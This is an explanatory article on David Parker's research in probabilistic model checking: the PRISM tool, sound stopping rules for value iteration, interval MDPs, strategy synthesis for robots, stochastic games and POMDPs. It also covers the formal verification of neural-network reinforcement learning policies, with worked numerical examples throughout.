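# David Parker's work on probabilistic model checking and the verification of learned policies

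## PRISM and the basics of probabilistic model checking, from 2001

David Parker is a professor of computer science at the University of Oxford who works on probabilistic model checking. This method uses a mathematical model of a system with random behaviour to compute the probability of a precisely defined event, such as the system crashing or reaching its destination in time. The work began with network protocols and has since moved to robots and to policies learned by neural networks. It is relevant to AI safety because it gives a proved probability of failure, whereas testing gives only an impression from the runs someone happened to try. However, the proof applies only to the model, which may not match the real system, and much of Parker's later work addresses that gap.

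Most of this research relies on PRISM, an open-source tool that Parker created as a PhD student at the University of Birmingham and still leads. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024), in *PRISM*, a talk on the tool's history, say that development began in 1998 and that the first public release was in 2001. The release came out in September. Marta Kwiatkowska supervised the PhD, and Gethin Norman was a co-author from the earliest PRISM papers. The thesis, Parker (2002), *Implementation of Symbolic Model Checking for Probabilistic Systems*, is dated 2002 on its title page, but Birmingham's repository lists it under 2003.

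The PRISM team moved to Oxford in July 2007, and the slides of Parker (2011), *Probabilistic Model Checking*, show that Parker was lecturing there in autumn 2011. Parker's teaching record lists courses at Birmingham from 2012, and Parker later became a professor there. According to Parker's home page, *David Parker*, a Turing Fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, for work on the formal verification of AI systems, began in October 2021, and Parker moved back to Oxford in September 2022. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker shared two awards for PRISM, the 2016 HVC award, from a verification conference in Haifa, and the 2024 ETAPS *Rance Cleaveland Test-of-Time Tool Award*. Nearly everything described below is joint work. In *Publications*, Parker lists 188 items and notes that most name their authors alphabetically, so author order does not show who did what.

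### Models, policies and properties

The simplest model is a Markov chain, which has a set of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next one. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a choice of action in each state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Parker co-wrote, defines an MDP by a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s.

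A simple example is a robot with three states: at the start, at the goal, and crashed. At the start, it can choose between two actions. The short route reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a crash. The long route reaches the goal with probability 0.5, crashes the robot with probability 0.05, and leaves it at the start with probability 0.45, in which case it can choose again.

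A policy determines how the choices in an MDP are made. In its most general form, it maps the history so far to a probability distribution over actions. With a policy fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and every event has a definite probability. Without one, "the probability of a crash" has no single value, so a model checker computes the largest or smallest value over all policies. If the designer controls the choices, the designer can look for a policy that maximises the probability of success and build that. The maximum probability of failure gives the worst case when the choices depend on an attacker or unpredictable timing. For reaching a target, there is always a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state, without memory or randomness. The robot has only two policies of this kind.

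Users state the event in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. PCTL, one of the logics in the first version of PRISM, bounds the probability that a path satisfies a condition. "The probability of shutdown occurring is at most 0.02" becomes `P<=0.02 [ F shutdown ]`, where F means "eventually". The formula `P>=0.9 [ !danger U goal ]` requires a probability of at least 0.9 that the system stays out of danger until it reaches the goal. Users can also ask for the probability itself instead of giving a bound. Later versions of PRISM added linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express longer tasks, such as inspecting three sensors in any order while avoiding some area.

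### From a model file to a number

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the first algorithms for this to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct. What the field lacked was software, and Parker's thesis gives that lack as a main reason for building PRISM. Its input is a short text in a language of guarded commands. The robot fits in a few lines:

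```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..2] init 0;  // 0 start, 1 goal, 2 crashed
  [short] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=1) + 0.2:(s'=2);
  [long]  s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.45:(s'=0) + 0.05:(s'=2);
  [stop]  s>0 -> (s'=s);
endmodule
```

The part before each arrow is the condition under which the command applies, and the part after it lists the possible outcomes with their probabilities. The property is `Pmax=? [ F s=1 ]`, the highest probability of ever reaching the goal.

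PRISM works in two phases. It first constructs the model: beginning at the initial state, it applies every command that can fire, records any state it has not met before, and carries on until no new ones turn up. Then it checks the property. A search of the graph picks out the states where the answer is exactly 0 or exactly 1 (here the crashed state and the goal). Numerical work handles the rest, usually by value iteration, which sets every unknown value to 0 and repeatedly applies

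$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, V_n(s').$$

For the robot, the values at the start are 0, 0.8, 0.86, 0.887, 0.899, 0.905 and so on, which are the best chances of reaching the goal within 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 steps. With one step left, the short route is better. With two, the robot should try the long route and fall back on the short one if it is still at the start, which gives 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.86. With no limit on steps, it should always take the long route. The values approach x, where x = 0.5 + 0.45x, so x = 0.5/0.55, or about 0.909.

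The number of states in a model tends to grow exponentially with the number of parts in the system. Ten robots with a hundred positions each have 10²⁰ joint positions, too many to store in a table with one row for each. This growth is the main limit on probabilistic model checking, and it was the subject of Parker's thesis.

In his thesis, Parker borrowed a solution from non-probabilistic model checking. He encoded each state as a string of bits, so that the table of transition probabilities became a function from bits to numbers. A multi-terminal binary decision diagram stores that function as a graph that tests one bit at a time and ends in a number, and it stores identical branches only once. Models written in a high-level language usually contain a lot of repetition, so this can save an enormous amount of memory. Parker used this method to analyse structured models with more than 7.5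 billion states.

Computed probabilities are often much less regular than the model they come from, so a diagram that stores them can grow large. Parker's hybrid method therefore keeps the transitions in a diagram and the computed values in a plain array. It was nearly as fast as conventional sparse matrices and let a typical workstation handle models about ten times larger. But the array still needs an entry for every state, and irregular models gain little from either the hybrid method or diagrams alone.

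Even so, researchers used the tools to analyse practical systems. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than 10¹⁰ states, and a study that checked two airbag designs against safety standards and traced the causes of the violations. Model checking also exposed a flaw in an earlier analysis of a fault-tolerant circuit design. By 2024 the PRISM bibliography listed more than 850 papers.

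### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration gets closer and closer to the right answer but generally never reaches it, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. For years PRISM and its competitors stopped when two successive rounds differed by less than a small tolerance, typically a millionth. But the values can change very little between rounds while they are still far from the right answer.

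Suppose a robot has only one route, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.0000005, crashes with the same probability and otherwise changes nothing. Success and crash are equally likely, so the probability of eventual success is 0.5. The first round of value iteration moves the value from 0 to 0.0000005. Because this change is below a millionth, the program stops and reports a chance of success of practically zero. PRISM has an option that removes a simple loop like this one algebraically, but value iteration is also slow when the path back to the start runs through many states. *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, a 2017 paper by Baier, Klein, Parker and colleagues, describes tests on an MDP of that kind with 41 states. The correct probability was 0.5, but PRISM returned about 0.1943 and a rival tool, MRMC, returned 0.

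Reinforcement learning mostly avoids the problem because it usually discounts future rewards, and the discount factor provides a safe stopping rule. Model checkers could not use this rule, because a discounted probability of crashing means little. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), every implementation relied on a best effort without guarantees until researchers found a sound rule a few years earlier.

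Interval iteration, which Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege published in 2014, computes two sequences of bounds. One starts from 0 and stays below the true value, and the other starts from 1 and stays above it. The program can stop when the two are within the tolerance of each other, because the true value lies between them. Their *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* gives a fuller treatment. For the first robot, the upper sequence runs 1, 0.95, 0.9275, 0.917, 0.913, 0.911. After five rounds the answer is certainly between 0.904 and 0.911, and sixteen rounds narrow the gap to under a millionth. The robot with the tiny probabilities would need nearly 14 million rounds, which is slow, but the program would not stop before the bounds were close enough.

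In MDPs, the upper sequence can get stuck. If the robot had a third action, "wait", that always left it at the start, the upper sequence would stay at 1 because waiting would always appear to preserve the start's current value. Interval iteration therefore first merges any group of states in which a policy could keep the system indefinitely.

Baier and colleagues extended the method from probabilities to expected costs, such as time or energy. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, but expected costs have no such preset upper bound, so they derived one from bounds on how often the system can return to each state. They also measured the errors the old rule had caused in practice. Of 294 combinations of model and property from PRISM's benchmarks, 67 had errors larger than the requested precision of one millionth, two had errors above a thousandth, and none had an error above a hundredth. The error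 was much larger for a model of an error handler that they encountered in separate work and had not designed to cause trouble. Value iteration gave 0.329 and interval iteration gave 0.687, and users cannot tell from the output whether a model has such a large error.

The extra running time was mostly modest, and interval iteration was added to PRISM in version 4.4 in July 2017. The bounds still assumed exact arithmetic, so they didn't account for the rounding that computers do. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) addressed this remaining source of error.

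### Probabilities known only within a range

These calculations take the model's probabilities as given. The long route's 0.05 chance of a crash might be estimated from a few dozen trial runs, and any error in that estimate carries into the result, however carefully the program iterates. Parker already warned in his thesis that verification results are only as dependable as the model.

An interval MDP represents the uncertainty by giving a range for each transition probability. In this example, the crash probability c on the long route can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2, and the probability of staying put falls from 0.45 to 0.3 as c rises. The chance of reaching the goal in one attempt remains 0.5, so always taking the long route succeeds with probability 0.5/(0.5 + c). This is 0.909 at c = 0.05, as before, but about 0.714 at c = 0.2, which is worse than the short route's 0.8. The two routes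 are equally likely to succeed at c = 0.125. If the robot is meant to maximise its guaranteed probability of success, it should now take the short route.

Suilen and colleagues describe the calculation as a game against "nature", an imaginary opponent who picks the probabilities from the allowed ranges so as to hurt the robot most. Robust value iteration adds nature's move to each round:

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_n(s').$$

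Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions that the ranges permit. The inner minimum comes from giving every outcome its lowest allowed probability and then assigning the remainder to outcomes from worst to best. On the long route, the lowest values are 0.5 for the goal, 0.3 for staying and 0.05 for a crash. These add up to 0.85, and the remaining 0.15 goes to the crash. After the first round, the start has a value of 0.8, from the short route. In the second round, the long route gives only 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74, so the value stays at 0.8 and the calculation ends.

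The robot can rely on that 0.8 wherever in its range the true crash probability lies. But if the long route was in fact safe, the robot gives up a 0.909 chance of success for this assurance. PRISM has supported interval MDPs since version 4.8, released in July 2023. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines the two kinds of interval. Its algorithm keeps a lower and an upper value for each state and assumes the worst probabilities for both.

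The simple inner step works because the algorithm can choose the worst-case probabilities separately for each state and action, a condition called rectangularity. Real uncertainties are often linked. If two stretches of corridor have the same wet floor, one unknown quantity governs both, yet the algorithm can treat one stretch as slippery and the other as dry if that gives the worst result. The guarantee still holds, because the separate choices include all the linked ones, but it may be much lower than necessary.

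## Synthesising strategies for robots, games and hidden states, 2011 to 2026

When a model checker computes the highest probability of reaching a goal, it also finds a policy that achieves it, which takes the action that gave the maximum in each state. The same calculation can be used to verify that every policy meets a requirement or to synthesise one that does, because every policy meets a requirement exactly when none violates it. From about 2011, Parker and colleagues worked increasingly on synthesis, which took them beyond MDPs with a single objective. A robot may have to balance its chance of success against the time taken, deal with agents that have their own goals, or act without knowing which state it is in.

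### Several objectives at once

Suppose a delivery robot has two policies. The careful one succeeds with probability 0.95 and takes 20 minutes on average, and the fast one succeeds with probability 0.80 and takes 10. Neither policy meets a requirement of at least 0.87 probability of success and at most 15 minutes on average. But if the robot tosses a fair coin before it sets out to choose between them, its success probability is 0.875 and its expected time is 15 minutes.

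A strategy can need random choices to meet two requirements at once, though never just to reach a target. Suppose a strategy that chooses between routes by flipping a coin has an average delivery time of 15 minutes. Some deliveries may still take longer, so the strategy doesn't suit someone who needs every parcel within 15 minutes.

*Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011) uses linear programming to compute policies for several objectives. Each action in each state has a variable for the expected number of times the policy takes that action there. Constraints ensure that the system leaves each state as often as it enters it. Success probability, expected time and expected energy are all weighted sums of these variables, so a solver can optimise one while limiting the others. In each state, the policy then chooses between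 actions in proportion to their variables.

Forejt and colleagues' running example is a machine with two jobs to do. A fast attempt takes 1 unit of time and 20 of energy, and fails with probability 0.1, in which case the machine has to try again. A slow attempt takes 3 units of time and 10 of energy, and always works. If the expected energy must not exceed 30, a policy without randomness has to do both jobs slowly, which takes 6 units of time. The best randomised policy attempts the first job fast with probability 5/6 and does the second slowly, for an expected time of 49/11, or about 4.45. They also used the method to design a power manager for an IBM disk drive that minimised power consumption subject to limits on the queue of requests and the number lost.

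The same technique lets a model checker verify a large system in parts, by proving a property of one component while assuming that another behaves well enough. A randomised consensus protocol with 65.6 million states was too large for PRISM to check as a whole, but checking it in parts took 28 minutes. The resulting bounds can be loose. For a smaller version of the protocol, checking in parts gave a bound of 98.42 on the maximum expected number of steps, when the true value was 89.

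Linear programs of this size need a lot of memory and are impractical for properties with a time limit. In *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012), Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker replaced them with value iteration. Their algorithm computes the Pareto curve, the set of trade-offs at which neither objective can improve unless the other gets worse. It combines the objectives into a single weighted score, solves the resulting single-objective problem, and repeats with different weights.

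For the delivery robot, the score could be the success probability minus a penalty for each minute. At a penalty of 0.01, the careful policy scores 0.75 and the fast one 0.70. At 0.02, the fast policy scores 0.60 and the careful one 0.55. Both score 0.65 at 0.015, so the algorithm tries that penalty next. If value iteration finds that 0.65 is the best possible score, no policy lies above the straight line between the two, and their mixtures make up the rest of the curve. If it finds a third policy that succeeds with probability 0.92 in 14 minutes, and so scores 0.71, that policy is a new corner. The algorithm then repeats this for each pair of neighbouring corners. Mixtures of the policies found so far bound the curve from below, and the lines given by the best scores bound it from above. The algorithm stops when the gap between these bounds is small enough.

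A curve can have exponentially many corners, but none of the benchmarks with two objectives needed more than 11 points. On a consensus model with 61,017 states, a query took 0.87 seconds with value iteration and 144 seconds with linear programming. Computing the whole curve for the largest model, a scheduler with about 2.5 million states, took an hour and a half. These experiments used the old stopping rule, so the curves lack sound bounds, but Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker report that smaller tolerances gave very similar results.

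### Robots that can finish only part of a task

At Birmingham, Parker applied these methods to mobile robots with Bruno Lacerda, Nick Hawes and Fatma Faruq. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account. The robot has a map of locations and the connections between them. It uses records of its past journeys to estimate how likely it is to get through each connection at a given time of day and how long the attempt will take. In one illustration, the probability that the robot gets stuck and needs human help is 0.1 at nine in the morning and 0.4 around lunchtime, when people crowd the corridor by the kitchen.

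The planner builds an MDP from a snapshot of these estimates. Using a snapshot keeps the model small enough to solve while the robot is working, but the probabilities stay fixed even if the task runs into lunchtime. Doors need an extra action because the robot has to check whether a door is open before it can go through.

Users write the task in co-safe linear temporal logic, the part of LTL for tasks that a robot can complete in a finite time, such as "visit three offices and stay out of the kitchen until you have done so". It excludes tasks that never end, such as "keep returning to the charger forever". A program translates the formula into an automaton, a machine whose state records how much of the task the robot has done. Each state of the combined model pairs a state of the robot's MDP with a state of the automaton. The robot completes the task when the automaton reaches its final state,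 so a model checker can treat the task as a standard reachability problem.

If one of the three offices is locked, the probability of completing the task drops to zero. Every action then gives the same probability, so a policy that only maximises it might leave the remaining offices unchecked. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes addressed this problem at the IJCAI conference in 2015, and the 2019 article refines their solution. They measure the distance from each automaton state to the final one, counting a step as harder if fewer combinations of events would trigger it. The robot earns a reward whenever it permanently reduces this distance. They leave the map out of the measure because, with a door locked, including it would put every state infinitely far from completion.

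The planner then maximises the probability of completing the whole task, maximises expected progress and minimises expected time, in strict order of priority. If time came first, the best policy might be to make the task impossible as quickly as possible, since time is counted only until no more progress can be made. But with a strict order, the robot will take any detour, however long, for a tiny gain in the probability of success. Planners can avoid this by allowing some slack between objectives. Lacerda and colleagues say that this would be easy to add but would make little difference here, because the three objectives are so closely related.

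Once the policy is fixed, model checking can also compute other properties of it, such as separate expected times for runs that succeed and runs that fail. These may be more useful for scheduling than a single average over both.

In the STRANDS project, the system ran on real robots in everyday buildings for more than eight months in total, which is good evidence that the planning is practical. But the planner treats its estimated probabilities as exact, rather than giving them ranges as an interval MDP does.

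Later work combined this approach with multi-objective synthesis. In *Multi-Objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees*, Lacerda, Parker and Hawes generate controllers that guarantee a probability of finishing the main task by a deadline and also try to satisfy optional goals. PRISM's list of publications includes two papers by Faruq, Lacerda, Hawes and Parker, from 2018 and 2024, on dividing tasks among a team of robots while planning how each robot will carry out its share.

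### Other agents with their own goals

An MDP can treat crowding in a corridor as random, but another vehicle or an attacker may respond to what the robot does. A stochastic game lets several players choose actions, and in the turn-based version only one player chooses in each state. In 2012, Taolue Chen, Vojtěch Forejt, Kwiatkowska, Parker and Aistis Simaitis introduced rPATL, a logic for stating what a group of players can achieve in such a game. The formula `<<drone>> P>=0.95 [ F target ]` means that the drone has a strategy that reaches the target with probability at least 0.95, whatever the other players do. Value iteration checks the formula by taking the maximum over actions in the drone's states and the minimum in the other players' states. The team built these methods into PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM.

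Turn-taking is unrealistic when agents act at the same moment. From 2018, Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Gabriel Santos extended PRISM-games to concurrent games, in which players choose without seeing each other's choices. In these games, a player may need to randomise even with one objective. Suppose a drone can fly through a north gap or a south gap while an opponent guards one of them. The drone always gets through an unguarded gap, gets through the guarded north gap with probability 0.5, and never gets through the guarded south gap. Always flying north guarantees a success probability of only 0.5. If the drone flies north with probability 2/3 and south with probability 1/3, it gets through with probability 2/3 whichever gap the opponent guards. PRISM-games finds such probabilities by solving a small linear program for each state in every round of value iteration.

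This analysis is zero-sum, meaning it assumes that the opponent wants the drone to fail. But most other road users, for instance, only want to get somewhere. So in 2019 the same four researchers added Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can do better by changing only their own. There may be many of these, and PRISM-games looks for one with the highest total payoff. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extended the approach to more than two groups of players. A 2022 paper added correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each player, and a fairness criterion for choosing between equilibria. Other work gave the players neural networks for perception.

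An equilibrium guarantee holds only if the other players play their part. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and step aside at the same moment. They pass if both step to their own left or both to their own right, and otherwise they collide. "Both step left" is an equilibrium under which they pass with probability 1. But if one robot comes from a different manufacturer and steps right while the other steps left, they are certain to collide. The definition of an equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that no player would gain by deviating, regardless of the harm to others. Under zero-sum analysis, the robot's best strategy is to toss a coin, which guarantees that it passes with probability 0.5 whatever the other robot does. This guarantee is much weaker, but it needs no assumption about the other robot's aims. Equilibria suit systems in which one designer controls all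 the agents or can make them follow an agreed rule, while the zero-sum guarantee is safer to rely on when the other agents are strangers or attackers.

Both kinds of analysis originally required exact transition probabilities. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) allows each probability to lie anywhere in an interval, as in an interval MDP. In the zero-sum case, "nature", which picks the probabilities, joins the opponent's side. For each pair of actions, the algorithm finds the worst probabilities in the permitted ranges, and then it solves the same kind of small linear program as before. He and Parker prove that the result is the same whether nature or the players choose first. The guarantee therefore covers every strategy of the opponent and every set of probabilities within the ranges.

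Equilibria are harder to make robust, because they must remain equilibria whichever probabilities turn out to be true. A game may have no such equilibrium even if it has one for each possible set of probabilities. The algorithm therefore tests each candidate by computing the most that either player could gain by deviating, and it stops early if no candidate passes. Nature's role also changes to minimising the two players' total payoff. The total therefore cannot fall below the reported value, but one player's share could do so under other probabilities in the ranges.

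He and Parker tested the method on existing benchmarks by widening each uncertain probability, typically by 0.01 in either direction. Zero-sum verification took at most twice as long as with exact probabilities and handled models with over 2 million states within two hours. Computing equilibria was limited to models with about 400,000 states and could take far longer than with exact probabilities. In one benchmark, two robots cross a 12-by-12 grid and must reach their goals by a deadline without colliding. Adding an uncertainty of 0.01 to each step raised the running time from under 9 seconds to 48 minutes and lowered the guaranteed sum of the robots' success probabilities by nearly a fifth, from 0.49 to 0.40.

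The method covers two players or two coalitions, and it requires the modeller to know which transitions are possible. A transition's probability interval can run from 0.001 to 0.1, for example, but it cannot include zero, which would allow for the transition being impossible.

### Acting without seeing the state

All these strategies require the players to see the current state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only observations, such as sensor readings. It can base its choices on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

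A robot might face two doors, one leading to the goal and the other down a staircase. Its sensor indicates the correct door with probability 0.8. The robot initially believes with probability 0.5 that the goal is on the left. One reading of "left" raises this to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Treating beliefs as states turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP, but one with infinitely many states, so a program cannot list them all.

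Gethin Norman, Parker and Xueyi Zou tackled this in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems* (2017) by computing values only at a finite grid of beliefs. When an action leads to a belief between grid points, the program takes a weighted average of the values at the surrounding points. Suppose the two-door robot may take one reading before it has to choose, and the reading can lead to a belief of 0.8. If the grid contains only the two certain beliefs, 0 and 1, which both have a value of 1, the program also assigns a value of 1 to the belief 0.8, although the true value is 0.8. If the grid also includes 0.5, where the value is 0.5, the average becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8, which is exact.

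For the maximum probability of success, this averaging can overestimate the true value but never underestimate it. It has the same effect as telling the robot which of the surrounding grid beliefs to hold, and extra information cannot hurt a robot that uses it well, so the grid gives an upper bound. For the lower bound, the program extracts a policy from the grid solution and computes how well that policy does with the robot's real beliefs, since the best policy must do at least as well. If the bounds are too far apart, the user can try a finer grid.

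A finer grid is not guaranteed to be enough. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a policy that reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every model. Even approximating the best probability to within a chosen error is undecidable. Algorithms can solve some narrower problems. They can find the best probability of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps, although this may take very long, and they can decide whether some policy reaches the goal with probability exactly 1.

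That last question differs from the question of whether policies can get arbitrarily close to 1, which is undecidable. If there is no limit on how many readings the two-door robot can take, it can wait until it is 99% or 99.9% sure, and so bring its chance of success arbitrarily close to 1. But no policy achieves 1, because the sensor never makes the robot certain.

Norman, Parker and Zou therefore don't guarantee any level of accuracy in advance. Their method still gives a pair of bounds that are sound in principle, and a policy that achieves the lower one. The grid also takes a lot of computation. With beliefs in steps of a tenth, 10 hidden states need 92,378 grid points and 20 need about 20 million.

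For larger problems, Shili Sheng, Parker and Lu Feng sought a narrower guarantee in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2024). A fast planner without guarantees chooses the actions, and a precomputed "shield" blocks any that would make it impossible to reach the goal with probability 1 without entering an unsafe state. This requirement is decidable, so the shield avoids the general problem of computing the best probability.

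## Verifying policies held in neural networks, 2020 to 2024

In the work described so far, the model checker computed the strategy itself. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network has already learned a policy by trial and reward, and the model checker has to determine whether that policy is safe. The network's inputs are usually continuous quantities such as angles and speeds, so the system has infinitely many states and PRISM cannot list them. The policy is also encoded in thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them when a car will brake or accelerate.

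From 2020 to 2022, Parker and Edoardo Bacci, a PhD student at Birmingham, published three papers on verifying neural network policies. All three use abstraction, which groups a system's infinitely many states into a finite model whose results bound those of the real system. Bacci's thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), covers the techniques, which build on PRISM.

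### MOSAIC: bounds over seven steps

Bacci and Parker (2020) introduced the MOSAIC algorithm in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It needs the trained network, exact equations for how the environment responds to each action, and a fault model, which gives the probability that the hardware does something other than what the network chose. In their experiments, the hardware carried out each action twice with probability 0.2.

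For a single starting state, this is an easy calculation. Each step has two possible outcomes, so seven steps give at most 128 runs. But a useful guarantee has to cover a range of infinitely many starting states.

MOSAIC therefore works with boxes, each of which gives a range for every variable, such as an angle between 1 and 2 degrees and a speed between 0 and 0.1. It first finds which action the network picks in each part of a box. To test for "push left", it adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network picks that action and positive where it does not. It then computes lower and upper bounds on this output over the box. If both are negative, the network always pushes left there, and if both are positive, it never does. Otherwise, MOSAIC cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half, which is called branch-and-bound.

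Suppose a robot on a straight track fails if it reaches 2.8 metres. Its network moves it 1 metre right from any position below 1 and 1 metre left from anywhere else, and a fault repeats the move with probability 0.2. The starting box runs from 0.5 to 1.5, and branch-and-bound splits it at 1. From the left half, the robot lands between 1.5 and 2 with probability 0.8, and between 2.5 and 3 with probability 0.2. The second box overlaps the failure region, so MOSAIC counts all of it as failure. From the right half, the robot moves away from the failure region.

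These boxes and probabilities form an MDP. The initial choice between the two halves represents uncertainty about where in the box the robot is. PRISM computes the maximum probability of failure over all such choices, which is 0.2 for one step. Bacci and Parker prove that this maximum is an upper bound on the probability of failure from every real state in the box.

The bound is exact for a robot that starts at 0.9 but too high for one that starts at 0.6, which can get no further than 2.6. MOSAIC can refine the bounds by splitting starting boxes where they are high. Cutting the left half at 0.75 shows that no start between 0.5 and 0.75 can lead to failure in one step. Over several steps the bounds tend to get looser, because the calculation may use the worst part of the box at every step, even if no single run passes through all of those parts.

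Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard control problems, a pendulum that the controller must keep upright and a cartpole, a pole balanced on a moving cart. The networks had three layers of 64 units, and MOSAIC handled horizons of up to seven steps on both problems. The pendulum's MDP grew from about 160,000 states to 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and the run took roughly 50 minutes. The cartpole's MDP had up to 75,000 states, and the run took roughly 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound on the probability of failure was zero, which proves that the controller cannot fail from there within seven steps, even with the faults. But training episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, so the guarantee covers only a very small part of what the controller was trained to do.

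### Safety with no time limit

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (2021), Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker removed the time limit but no longer calculated probabilities. Their method checks whether the system can ever reach a bad state. It allows for disturbances, such as sensor errors within a given range, but treats every value in the range as possible. A policy that fails once in a million runs therefore counts as unsafe, just like one that fails every time.

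The method computes a set that contains every state reachable after one step, then another for two steps, and so on. If a new set lies entirely inside the earlier ones, the system can never leave the states already covered. If none of those states is unsafe, the policy is safe forever.

Whether this works depends on the shape of the sets. In one of the test problems, adaptive cruise control, a network controls a car that follows another car along a straight road. Suppose the follower is always exactly 8 metres behind a lead car that is between 40 and 50 metres along the road. A box bounds the two positions separately, with the follower between 32 and 42 metres, so it includes a crash that cannot happen, with the follower at 42 metres and the lead car at 40. Octagons, which also bound the sums and differences of pairs of variables, preserve the 8-metre gap. But they also bound the cars' distance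 along the road, which grows for as long as they drive, so the sets never repeat.

Bacci and colleagues solved this with template polyhedra, shapes whose faces point in directions the user chooses in advance. For cruise control, they chose directions that measure the gap between the cars, the difference in their speeds, the lead car's speed and the follower's acceleration, and ignored absolute position.

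The method uses mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables in a linear program must be whole numbers, to find how far a set extends in each direction. The networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For each unit, a variable that can only be 0 or 1 records which case applies. Once these variables have values, the network is linear, so a solver can find the furthest reachable point exactly. Where the equations of motion are not linear, the method replaces them with a table of intervals guaranteed to contain the true values.

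They trained several networks for each problem, all with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and allowed 300 seconds per proof. The method proved that all 11 controllers for a bouncing ball were safe, and 20 of 22 for cruise control. On the cartpole, it proved four of six safe with time steps of 0.001 seconds and three of six with steps of 0.02 seconds. The cartpole proofs required only that the pole stay up, not that the cart stay within the limits of its track.

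When the cruise-control sensors could be wrong by up to 0.05, the number of controllers proved safe fell from 20 to 5. Bacci and colleagues take this to mean that only a small fraction of the controllers remained safe. But the method cannot prove a controller unsafe, so some of the other 17 may be safe too. Its reliance on hand-designed templates is another limitation, since it proved nothing on cruise control or the cartpole when the templates were boxes or octagons.

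### Policies that choose at random

Many reinforcement learning algorithms produce policies that choose actions at random, for example braking with probability 0.7 and accelerating with probability 0.3. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bacci and Parker extended their approach to these policies.

MOSAIC could cut a box where the network switches actions. With a random policy, the probability of braking might be 0.60 at one point and 0.61 right beside it, so cutting the box would never produce parts with a single fixed probability. Bacci and Parker therefore used an interval MDP, which needs only a range for each part, such as 0.60 to 0.75. The range covers differences between the states in a group, whereas in the earlier robot example it covered ignorance about the world. PRISM then calculates an upper bound on the chance of failure by using the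 worst part of each group and the worst probabilities in that part's range.

Wide ranges would make this bound useless, so the algorithm splits a group until the range for every action is narrower than a chosen threshold. To choose each cut, it samples 1,000 points in the group, computes the network's probabilities at each, and searches for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones. It uses the samples only to choose cuts and computes the final ranges with mixed-integer programming, so the bound remains sound.

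The table shows some of the results, with groups shaped as boxes or octagons. To save time, the algorithm can also merge a new group into an earlier one that contains it.

| Problem and horizon | Shape | Merging | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | Boxes | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | Boxes | No | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | Octagons | Yes | 0 | 33 |
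| Cruise control, 7 steps | Boxes | No | 0.040 | 176 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Octagons | Yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Octagons | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum, 6 steps | Boxes | No | 0.057 | 69 |

The ball fails if it stops bouncing. The analysis with octagons proved that it cannot fail within 20 steps, whereas boxes with merging gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure. The whole 0.63 came from the abstraction, because the boxes were so large that they took in most of the other states the ball visited and eventually overlapped with failure states. A high bound is therefore a reason to try a finer abstraction before concluding that the policy is unsafe.

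The method gives no lower bounds, so the true probability of a crash in cruise control may be anywhere from 0 to 0.031. Finer abstractions take longer to check, and Bacci and Parker could typically check at most six or seven steps of the two harder problems within three hours. If each step of cruise control lasts 0.1 seconds, as in the 2021 paper, seven steps cover 0.7 seconds of driving.

### Asking the network instead of analysing it

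In 2024, Gross and Spieker objected in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* that all three methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons. They did not measure this, but the two later methods scale poorly because they use mixed-integer programming, which needs a 0-or-1 variable for every ReLU unit. In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables.

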